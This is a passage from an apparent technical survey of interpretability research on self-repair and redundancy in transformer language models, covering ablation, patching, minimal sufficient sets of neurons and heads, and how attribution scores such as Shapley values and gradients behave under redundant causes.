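If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the removal. Similarly, Oskin's removals lowered the logit by about half the amount expected from the removed parts' contributions.

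Some of this repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, with no later heads or neurons to respond. The cause is the final normalisation. Let S be the number by which the model divides the stream in the intact run, and S′ the number after the ablation. Then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Strong contributions tend to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing one usually makes the stream shorter and S′ smaller than S. Suppose the old logit is 20, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.40 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets most of the head's effect, and the logit falls by 0.11 instead of 0.5.

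However, this kind of repair can't explain why the model still gives the same answer, and so why the yes-or-no function f is unchanged. The final normalisation multiplies every token's score by the same factor, so apart from any fixed bias terms it doesn't change their order. It can hide a loss in a logit or a margin, but if the ablation has put the wrong token ahead, rescaling won't put the right one back in front. Earlier normalisation steps might explain the unchanged answer, because they change the input to later layers.

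How much repair comes from rescaling depends on the experiment, including the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over the tokens where the head mattered most. They treat this as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the scaling factor decreased for about 91% of such tokens with resampling ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Researchers who report changes in logits can easily remove the effect of rescaling by holding the factor at its value from the unablated run.

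### Reduced opposition

Late MLP neurons account for another part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that opposed the correct token in the intact run and opposed it less after an earlier head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the most responsive neurons varied across tokens rather than forming a fixed reserve. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

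Some attention heads do something similar by lowering the logit of a token that earlier parts of the model already predict. This is called copy suppression, and removing those earlier parts weakens it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides repair into the release of copy suppression, the final normalisation, and a remainder called the backup response. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, the backup response accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

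The paper defines the backup response as the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, so it counts neurons that merely reduce their opposition as well as real backups. Separating the two would require knowing the sign of each component's contribution in the intact run. Without that, we can't conclude that spare pathways accounted for half the effect.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found that repair doesn't require removing a head. The experiment rounded the weights of some heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor method, which left the heads active but less effective. Later parts of the network still compensated.

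### A switch or a slope

Removing a component completely gives only one data point, which can't show whether the rest of the network switches to a backup or adjusts in proportion to the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the size of the intervention. They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these core neurons to a range of values, described by a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 the midpoint between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and at λ = −1 its value for the opposite version.

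For each later unit, they measured how much it contributed to the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the values at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on at some threshold would instead stay flat and then rise. Fifty-two of the 68 had a negative slope, so they contributed more to the right verdict as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

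Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition exists before any ablation, and that ablation releases it, which looks like repair. In their data, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two percentages have different denominators. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced a neuron's value with one from a nearly identical sentence, which probably changed the length of the stream much less than removing a head does.

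The results are good evidence against a single sharp threshold, but the lines describe averages over many prompts. If a backup switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still look like a slope.

A negative slope can also mean two different things. Take two invented units:

| Unit | Own | γ | Contribution in the intact run | Contribution with the core signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
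| Opponent | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Restrained backup | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The opponent and the restrained backup are both counterweights by the paper's definition. When the core signal is gone, the opponent stops doing harm, while the restrained backup, which was giving a little support, gives much more. The backup is a spare source of the answer, even though its response is a straight line. The heads that Wang and colleagues saw contributing slightly before the knockout and strongly afterwards look more like restrained backups. A slope therefore doesn't rule out a spare pathway, but it does imply that any backup is partly active from the start, rather than silent as in the truth table.

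Layers often oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in ordinary runs, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had just written. The cosine similarity between the two outputs was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposed. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

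So some later layers would oppose a component less after its removal even if the model had no backups. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where the best-studied backup heads are, so it can't explain those heads. Models with the pattern may show self-repair for a different mix of reasons.

### A flip without any repair

Patching and ablation disagree when copying in one component's activation is enough to flip an answer, but ablating the same component leaves the answer unchanged. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that this disagreement does not imply that the network repaired itself after the ablation.

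The proof constructs a network that adds up the contributions of several components, which Khemais calls carriers, and decides by the sign of the total. Take the version with three carriers and a fixed term of 0.5. On one input each carrier contributes −0.5, so the total is

0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1

and the network correctly gives the negative answer. On a second input, which calls for the positive answer, each carrier contributes +1.

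Patching any one of the three carriers from the second input into the first changes its contribution from −0.5 to +1. This raises the total by 1.5 to +0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating any one carrier only removes its −0.5, so the total becomes −0.5 and the answer stays the same. In both cases the other two carriers contribute exactly what they did before, so the network has not reacted to the intervention.

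The two methods disagree because patching changes the total by the difference between a carrier's contributions on the two inputs, while ablation removes its contribution on one of them. Either effect can therefore be large when the other is small. A carrier that contributed the same large amount on both inputs would show the reverse pattern, in which patching it does nothing but ablating it flips the answer.

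The example also fits the algebra of minimal sufficient sets. With two carriers intact, the total is −0.5 and the answer is right, but with only one the total is 0, which gives no decision. Any two of the three carriers therefore form a minimal sufficient set. In the intact run all three pairs are complete at once, so the answer is overdetermined even though the network has no separate backup.

In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since contributions there usually add up and each has a measurable effect. In Khemais's example, the contributions add up in this way and the yes-or-no answer is still overdetermined. Each ablation changes the total by 0.5, which a graded measure would detect.

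Khemais also tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up the value that belongs to a key. A marker indicated whether the key was written plainly or in code. In one network, patching the output of a single MLP flipped the answer 85% of the time, but ablating the weights that produce that output left 57% of answers right. Ablation had a clearly smaller effect than patching, but its effect was far from null.

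Unlike the constructed example, trained networks react. Removing a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, and hence the MLP's output. Khemais measured the size of this reaction as the gap between the score predicted with the other parts held fixed and the score the network actually produced. Across 39 ablations, the larger the gap, the less often the theory that assumes no reaction predicted the network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). The first 14 ablations had suggested a clean cutoff between success and failure, but it did not hold for the other 25. The gap is therefore useful for ranking ablations, but it gives no level below which one can safely ignore the reaction.

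In one of the trained networks, the network's reaction to ablation did harm. Ablating one head made the network treat plain keys as coded on 93% of the test inputs. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well restored the right answer for plain keys on 99.7% of them, though the network then failed on coded keys. So when the head is ablated, putting the MLP back destroys the correct behaviour on plain keys, which violates monotonicity. As in the toy XOR network, ablating the head breaks the behaviour even though the head is not a necessary component.

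## Do language models hold several sufficient sets for one output?

To show that an output has several sufficient sets, a researcher has to find at least two groups of components that each preserve the output alone, and neither group can contain the other. Experiments in 2026 found such groups in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they tested one position in the text at a time, and sometimes only a few layers. Other outputs depended on a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Some results that researchers have interpreted as redundancy also have a simpler explanation.

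### Eight components out of 46,080

Oskin's keep-only experiment, introduced earlier, tests sufficiency directly. The model, which Oskin trained from scratch, has 46,080 neurons and attention channels. Oskin keeps a few of them at the position where the model makes its prediction and zeroes the rest there. Those kept then recompute their values from whatever remains in the residual stream.

Zeroing nearly everything also removes whatever favoured other tokens, so a group could pass this test without doing anything. Oskin therefore also zeroed every component, and excluded the 12% of the 150 predictions for which the input embedding alone gave the same token.

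There are more than 10³² possible groups of eight, so Oskin used a search with three stages:

1. **Seed.** Start with the largest contributors to the token's logit, taking just enough of them that removing them together would change the token.
2. **Repair.** If this group doesn't reproduce the token when kept alone, find the member whose contribution has fallen most and restore the components that normally drive it. Repeat until the token returns.
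3. **Cut.** Drop members, least important first, until losing any one more would change the token.

The search found a sufficient group for 115 predictions, with a median size of eight. Random groups of eight never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so on only 7% of predictions. Large groups weren't always sufficient either, since the failed searches had restored an average of 489 components without bringing the token back. Most of the groups also didn't produce the same token in other texts. When Oskin kept them at a position in a different text where the full model gives another token, the original token appeared only 7% of the time.

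Oskin reports three counts for this model, all of them medians:

| Components | What they do | How Oskin finds them |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | carry 90% of the net contribution to the token's logit | adds up contributions in the intact run, largest first |
| 13 | change the token when removed together | removes the largest contributors, one more each time, until the token changes |
| 8 | reproduce the token when kept alone at that position | runs the three-stage search |

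The contributions behind the 53 poorly predict the effect of removing components. The removals mentioned earlier did only 42% to 50% of the damage that the contributions predict, whether Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 contributors. Oskin attributes the difference to the remaining components, but some of it may come from the final rescaling, because these figures use raw logits. In the released GPT-2, the same calculation gives a negative ratio, which is impossible for real damage.

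Oskin removes the 13 components together, so the result shows only that they contain a cut set, not that each one is necessary. In a monotone network, the 13 would include at least one member of every sufficient set, so at most 13 sufficient sets could be disjoint from one another. If the eight components were the only sufficient set, removing any one of them would change the token. The need for larger removals therefore suggests that other sufficient sets exist. This evidence is weak, though, because Oskin removes components strictly in order of contribution and could miss a smaller cut set.

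For 27% of predictions, Oskin could remove every component in the group that carries 90% of the contribution, and the model still gave the same token, so the remaining components are sufficient without that group. By contrast, the model predicts "have" after a text ending in "then you just", and some predictions like this one depend on a single component. Eighteen components are enough to produce "have", but removing one early attention channel from the intact model changes the token. If the network is monotone for this prediction, every sufficient set includes that channel.

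### Running the search from a different start

Oskin also ran the search from a random group of components the same size as the usual seed. This search succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% from the usual seed, and the median set had six members from either start. The sets found from the two starts had a Jaccard index of 0.31. This index is the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets, so two six-member sets that share three members have an index of 0.33. Random sets of the same sizes have an index of 0.0004.

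The two sets had no members in common for a fifth of the predictions where both searches succeeded. This is the clearest evidence so far that a language model can hold separate sufficient sets for one token. No component at that position is necessary for those predictions, because a necessary component would be in both sets.

Oskin describes such predictions as overdetermined, but the test shows only redundancy. The remaining parts recompute from a residual stream that lacks the removed parts' output, so they may activate more or less strongly than in the intact model. Two sets can each be sufficient alone even if one contributes little when both are present.

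*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, close to VanderWeele and Richardson's definition of a sufficient cause. A set of components should reproduce the output no matter which other components are present, not only when all the others are removed. The paper checks this by ablating the other components by random amounts.

Some of Oskin's sets might fail that test, because the networks are not fully monotone. In the models trained for the study, on 11% to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing more of the top contributors restored a token that a smaller removal had changed. Without monotonicity, the cut stage may also stop too early, at a set where removing any one member would make the set insufficient but removing several at once might not.

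Oskin found that removing a group changes nearly the same predictions whether its outputs are replaced with zeros, averages or values from another input, but that the results of keeping only a group vary severalfold with the replacement value. One check used a more natural background, replacing each layer's missing output with what a fixed linear map predicts from the layer's input. A simpler version of the search still found small sufficient sets against this background, with a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when it used zeros.

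The eight components are not a complete mechanism for producing the token, because the attention channels among them read from earlier positions, all of which the model processes normally. The search also uses the known answer at every step, so it can show that a small set exists but can't predict which components it contains. The set sizes it finds are upper bounds, because the search may have missed a smaller set.

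Oskin repeated the search on twelve models trained by other people and found median sizes from 2 to 16 components. The two largest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, both had a median of 2. But these medians cover only the predictions where the search succeeded, which was 47 of 60 for Mistral and 32 of 60 for Qwen. The predictions where it failed may need much larger sets.

Across all these models, 79% to 100% of the distinct components in the sufficient sets appeared for only one prediction. Oskin concludes that the sets are mostly specific to their predictions. But if each prediction has several sufficient sets, some of this variety may come from which set the search happened to find.

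### Six neurons for a word after "an"

If a group of neurons is small enough, a researcher can test every subset instead of searching. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) does this for six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers ablated all the other MLP neurons in those layers except four that are active on a large share of all prompts, and left the rest of the model running.

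They measured the damage as a KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the next token haven't changed and grows as they move away from the original. These are averages over 100 prompts:

| Neurons kept, of the six | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| none | 4.56 |
| layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
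| all but layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| all but layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |

Shilov and colleagues count a group as sufficient if the divergence is at most 0.2. The neurons from layers 14 and 5 meet this standard together but neither does alone, so they form a minimal sufficient set within these layers. There must be at least one more such set, because the other five neurons still meet the standard when either member of the pair is missing.

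The number of sufficient sets depends on the limit. At a looser limit of 0.5, four of the five pairs that include the layer-14 neuron are sufficient, and so is the pair from layers 5 and 12. At least two of those four pairs share no neuron with the pair from layers 5 and 12. But if adding neurons never increases the damage, every subset that contains neither the layer-14 nor the layer-5 neuron fails at either limit.

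Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", since the neurons do the same job to different degrees. That seems a better description than a main circuit with a backup. The strongest neuron does more on its own than any other, yet removing it barely changes what the group does.

The wider results are also a reason not to assume monotonicity. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons from the intact model gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing almost every MLP neuron in the same six layers gave only 3.15. Once those six are removed, the other neurons in those layers seem to make the prediction worse.

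The researchers found thousands of such neuron groups by looking for neurons that were repeatedly influential on the same prompts. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group was necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how common small sufficient groups are, because the method can miss some. But the result does mean the vowel neurons are an unusually clean case.

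### From "Scar" to "Simba"

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of twelve MLP neurons to find out how many neurons in a group are needed. The study followed a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 91%. Yavuz used smaller models and different groups of neurons from Goodfire's.

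In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B was given two options for the capital of each of ten countries. Zeroing twelve selected neurons lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing the same twelve activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons affected the margin, but their activations hardly varied between questions, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

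Yavuz still counted between 15 and 306 minimal sets per question in this study. A set qualified if it produced at least half the full group's effect, whether or not it changed the answer. The number of sets therefore depends partly on the threshold, and the answer itself is no basis for choosing one threshold over another.

The second study used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and patched in their activations from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the intermediate name above the final one.

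| Model | Questions flipped by all twelve neurons | Smallest flipping subset, across questions | Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Patching twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Patching the selected neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, by a median of 85% to 92% depending on the model. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than importing "Simba".

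Yavuz concludes that the changed answer often has several possible causes, since two separate parts of the group can each produce it. In Rothman's terms, the two sets of patches are alternative sufficient causes of "Simba", with the rest of the network as background. For the original answer, each flipping subset is a cut set, because patching it stops the model from answering "Scar" even though the other subset is untouched. If the two subsets were backups for each other, the model would still answer "Scar" after losing either one, so disjoint flipping subsets show that the original answer needs something from both.

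A household light works the same way. It goes out if someone removes the bulb or cuts the wire, so darkness has two sufficient causes even though the light has no spare bulb or wire.

Redundancy in the original answer appears inside a flipping subset instead. If a minimal subset has four neurons, the output is still "Scar" after patching any three of them. Patching the full group flipped the answers to 28 questions, and for eight of these, patching a single neuron was enough. Given these replacement values and assuming monotonicity, that neuron was necessary for the original answer.

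A simple case shows how far apart the two kinds of evidence can be. Suppose six neurons matter equally, and patching each one lowers the margin by 1:

| Margin before patching | Neurons to patch for a flip | Two disjoint flipping subsets? | Neurons to leave intact to keep the answer | Two disjoint sufficient sets for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | yes | 4 | no |
| 3.5 | 4 | no | 3 | yes |

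The less confident answer has two separate groups that can flip it, but no two separate groups that can preserve it. The reverse is true for the more confident answer. Yavuz's data show the same trend for flipping subsets, since disjoint ones existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. This pattern is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

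Real neurons don't all matter equally, and an answer can have disjoint sets of both kinds. The existing runs could show whether it does for each question. Patching some of the twelve neurons leaves the others intact, so the same 4,096 results also show which groups preserve "Scar", though Yavuz counts only the subsets whose patching loses it. In the four questions where patching all twelve did not change the answer, some sufficient set must lie outside the group.

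These experiments are small, with at most eleven questions per model. Yavuz also chose the twelve neurons mainly for their individual effects, which could leave out neurons that matter only in combination. The evidence for the disjoint subsets comes only from the margin, since Yavuz didn't check what text the model generates under them.

### When removing a whole group changes nothing

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, mentioned earlier, used joint ablations to argue for redundancy in Geneformer, a gene-expression model with 324 attention heads. The study used the model's attention patterns to predict which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

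The study ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known gene regulation, then tried 13 head ablations. Removing the top 5 or 10 heads left the score at 0.704. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 0.703 and removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, but neither drop was significant. Removing all the heads in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. But removing 20 random heads caused a small but significant drop, to 0.697. The paper calls this pattern "distributed redundancy".

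A joint null result rules out the possibility that the top 50 heads are backups only for one another, because removing all of them would then have lowered the score. Either the heads have a backup elsewhere or they are irrelevant. To support redundancy, a researcher would need to find a second group that can also be removed safely, then show that removing both groups lowers the score. None of the 13 conditions does this.

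The model's layout suggests that several of the components were irrelevant to this score. The paper gives the baseline score of 0.704 for attention patterns in layer 13, so the ablation tests appear to use that layer. Information flows forward through the network, so nothing in layer 14 or 15 can change attention in layer 13. The MLP in layer 13 can't change it either, because it runs after that layer's attention. These are the places where deletion left the score at exactly 0.704, including the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 15. Deleting the MLP output of layer 8, which can affect layer 13, did lower the score.

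The same explanation may cover some of the top-ranked heads. Later layers matched the gene database best, so a ranking based on that match would favour heads that come too late to affect attention in layer 13, while random heads would include more early ones. Removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's final output 23 times as much as removing random heads, which the paper takes as proof that the ablations worked. But late heads can change the final output without affecting attention in layer 13. These null results are therefore better evidence that the heads are irrelevant to the chosen score than that they are redundant.

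*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablates features in threes as well as in pairs, and reports massive redundancy among them. Testing triples is useful because pairs can miss parts that matter only when two others are gone, as in the network with six components.

### Joint ablations in language models

Joint ablations of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, have given mixed results. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models by mean ablation. Every model kept some of the capability, but the loss ranged from 3.6% of the model's gain on the task, in GPT-2 large, to 63.7%. GPT-2 medium lost 4.7%. In these two GPT-2 models, other components provided most of the capability after the ablation, but the results don't show whether they already provided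 it before the heads were removed or took over afterwards.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found a sharper limit in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one induction head had little effect on the model's ability to detect a pattern, but removing more than three effectively disabled it. These heads may form a cut set whose members can substitute for one another, but the paper also reports that the model began to produce broken output, so the larger removals may have damaged much more than pattern detection. A control task that doesn't need induction would help distinguish these two explanations.

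*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* includes a control of this kind. In five models that answer questions about images, the researchers removed the 2.5% to 4.8% of heads that they had identified by patching. When they asked for general knowledge, such as the usual colour of strawberries when the image showed a blue one, 68% to 96% of the answers changed to the colour in the image. When they asked for the colour in the image, at most 7.5% of the answers changed, so the removal did not simply break the models. For most of the knowledge questions, the remaining heads could not supply the answer, so the removed heads contain a cut set.

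Shilov and colleagues found that some neuron groups have much less redundancy than the vowel neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one neuron from a group that copies a name from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so every sufficient subset of that group probably includes this neuron. But the researchers measured this with the other MLP neurons in the group's layers already ablated, so the intact model might have another way to copy the name. To show that the neuron is necessary, they would have to remove it alone from the intact model.

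*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies a handful of neurons whose alteration cripples all of a model's language abilities. In control experiments, masking up to 1,000 neurons elsewhere, including the highest-ranked ones in the attention layers, made the models only slightly worse at predicting text. Neurons that a model needs for all its language would belong to every sufficient set for every output, so finding them doesn't help explain why the model produced one token rather than another.

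## What do ablation and attribution scores measure when causes are redundant?

Researchers usually average the effect of an ablation over many prompts, then rank components by that average or by a score that approximates it with less compute. When a behaviour has several sufficient sets, the average depends on how often each set is available. Different scores can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

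### The same head on different prompts

Epidemiologists average over people in much the same way. Gatto and Campbell use an invented study of liver cancer to show how far the number of excess cases (those that would not have occurred without the exposure) can fall below the number of etiologic cases (those the exposure helped cause). The disease has two sufficient causes, or pies. One contains a gene deletion, aflatoxin (a poison from mould) and an unknown factor, and the other contains hepatitis C, alcohol and another unknown factor. For twelve years, the researcher follows 100 people with the deletion and 100 others who are identical except that they lack it.

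Five people with the deletion get cancer, and so do three of their counterparts without it, so the risk ratio is 5/3, or about 1.7. But one of those three counterparts fell ill later than the matching person with the deletion, through the other pie. Without the deletion, only two of the five would have been ill by the time they actually fell ill, so the etiologic ratio is 5/2, or 2.5. The observed ratio is 67% of that, and the one person who would have fallen ill later accounts for the whole gap. If there were one more such person, the observed ratio would be 1.25, although the deletion would have contributed to just as many cancers. Counting cases per year of follow-up doesn't fix this, since the rate ratio is also 1.7. Randomised trials have the same problem, because the error comes from the second pie and not from a difference between the groups.

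Gatto and Campbell add that redundancy can mislead people who want to prevent the disease. Suppose the pie with aflatoxin is much more common and usually completes first, but a study misses aflatoxin because of redundancy. A campaign against alcohol would then prevent few cancers.

A network has no moment of onset, so the translation is not exact. The nearest counterpart of an etiologic case is a prompt for which some minimal sufficient set contains the head. The counterpart of an excess case is a prompt for which every such set contains it, so that ablating the head ends the behaviour. Suppose a model shows a behaviour on 80 of 100 prompts, and the head belongs to a sufficient set on 50 of them. The effect of ablating it depends on how many of those 50 also have a spare set without the head:

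| Number of prompts | Spare set common | Spare set rare |
|---|---|---|
| Head's set and a spare set | 40 | 5 |
| Head's set only | 10 | 45 |
| Only sets without the head | 30 | 30 |
| Behaviour in the intact model | 80 | 80 |
| Behaviour after ablating the head | 70 | 35 |

The ablation lowers the count by 10 in one case and by 45 in the other, though the same head takes part equally often in both. If the network is monotone, the drop is only a lower limit on how often the head takes part, so a drop of 10 is consistent with the head taking part anywhere from 10 to 80 times.

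A head's apparent strength also depends on its partners, as in Rothman and Greenland's example of the yellow-shanked fowl. The partners determine how often the head's set is available across prompts, and the spare sets determine how often an ablation reveals the head's contribution when its set is available.

Rothman and Greenland also point out that heritability indices, which estimate how much of a disease is inherited, leave out any gene that everyone in the population carries. Resampling ablation likewise misses a head whose output hardly varies between prompts.

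The choice of prompts can also change which components rank highest. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied why language models state high confidence in wrong answers. They gave factual questions to two models, each with about 3 billion parameters, then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They measured confidence as the average logit for a group of high numbers minus the average for a group of low ones.

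Substituting the true answer lowered this measure on some questions and raised it on others. Zhao and colleagues searched for components using only the questions where it fell sharply, because opposite responses could cancel out in their gradient-based score. When they repeated the search on questions where confidence rose, none of the top ten components matched the original ten, but rewording the request for a confidence score preserved six to eight of them. The paper treats the lack of overlap as evidence that the original components are specific to overconfidence. It also suggests that a ranking based on all the wrong answers would have mixed two mechanisms and might have missed important parts of both.

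The size of the effect can vary even when the components are much the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, eight of the top ten components were the same for PopQA, a set of open-ended questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Mean-ablating the top ten reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 97% on PopQA but by only 3% on MMLU. This resembles Rothman and Greenland's pattern of a constant mechanism with varying strength. But the model was much less overconfident on MMLU before ablation, so there was less to correct.

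Rankings of very small components can differ between two halves of one dataset. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by how much ablating them harmed a model's predictions of reasoning text. The median effect of ablating one of the model's 250,880 neurons was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding error could produce. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059, so a ranking of single neurons in this model would be mostly noise. The paper attributes the tiny effects to cancellation as well as redundancy, and finds that attention heads are large enough to measure one at a time.

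### Scores on an OR and an AND

Scores can disagree on a single prompt too, without any noise. Take two components, a and b. In an OR either is enough for the behaviour, and in an AND the behaviour needs both. With f equal to 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if not, three common scores are

effect of ablating a = f(a and b intact) − f(only b intact)

effect of restoring a alone = f(only a intact) − f(neither intact)

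interaction = f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. It averages what a component adds over every possible order of restoring the components. Two components can be restored in only two orders, so here the Shapley value is the average of a component's ablation effect and its restoration effect.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes for a small change in a component's activation, so computing one requires graded versions of the two gates. Let a and b range from 0 to 1, with OR as min(1, a + b) and AND as max(0, a + b − 1).

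| Score | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one component | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| Restoring one component alone | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| Shapley value | ½ for each | ½ for each |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |
| Gradient with both at full strength | 0 for each | 1 for each |

A member of the OR gets an ablation score of 0, the same as an irrelevant component. A member of the AND gets 1, the same as a component that produces the behaviour alone. Shapley values are better at finding irrelevant components. In the six-component network described earlier, no single ablation changes the behaviour, but the Shapley values are 0.37 for A, 0.20 each for D and E, 0.12 each for B and C, and 0 for F.

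In a monotone network, where restoring a component never hurts performance, a component has a Shapley value of zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Restoring a member of a minimal sufficient set improves performance in at least one order of restoration, and no other order can cancel that gain. In a network that isn't monotone, a component that helps in some orders and hurts in others can average to zero.

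However, Shapley values can't distinguish the OR from the AND, because all four components have the same value. This matters for pruning, where engineers delete parts of a network to make it smaller. They could delete either member of the OR, but neither member of the AND, without losing the behaviour.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) prunes attention heads using an approximation that shows where the two halves come from:

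Shapley value ≈ component's own term + ½ × the sum of its pair interactions

A component's own term is the effect of restoring it alone. The formula gives each component 1 − ½ in the OR and 0 + ½ in the AND. The paper applies the formula to the entropy of attention patterns, a measure of how varied they are, rather than to a behaviour. If it were applied to a behaviour, the scores could be badly wrong because the formula leaves out interactions among three or more components. If three heads can each do a job alone, the formula gives each of them 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, although the true Shapley value is ⅓. A rule that deletes the lowest-scoring heads might then delete all three. The three mutually substitutable heads in *Gotta Catch them all* may be such a group.

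Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, unlike the shares that epidemiologists attribute to different causes. In Rothman and Greenland's example of smoking and drinking, smoking adds 3 cases among people who don't drink and 9 among people who do, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. Drinking adds 2 or 8, which average to 5. Of the 12 cases among people with both habits, Shapley values therefore attribute 50% to smoking and 42% to drinking, and the remaining 8% is the one case that would have occurred anyway. The epidemiologists' shares are 75% and 67%, which add up to more than 100%, but the 75% measures how much of the cancer among people with both habits would not have occurred if they had never smoked.

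The interaction in this example is 9 − 3 = 6, the difference between what smoking adds for drinkers and what it adds for non-drinkers. If neither habit ever prevents cancer, this is the number of people who needed both habits minus the number for whom either was enough, so it could be 6 − 0 or 8 − 2. An interaction averaged over prompts is also a net figure. If two heads form an OR on half the prompts and an AND on the other half, their average interaction is zero, the same as for two heads that never interact.

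### When the gradient is zero

Ablating components one at a time takes a separate run for each, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. But gradients miss redundant causes too. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a small network that computes min(1, a + b). When a and b are both 1, the output is saturated, or flat, because their sum is well above the cap. A small change to either input therefore has no effect on the output, and neither does setting one of them to zero.

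Saturation can also occur without redundancy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with a single input x, the function 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034. Ablation therefore shows that x matters, while the gradient understates its effect. In the OR, both scores are zero. A component with a small gradient and a large ablation effect is therefore probably saturated on its own, but a component that scores zero on both could be redundant or irrelevant.

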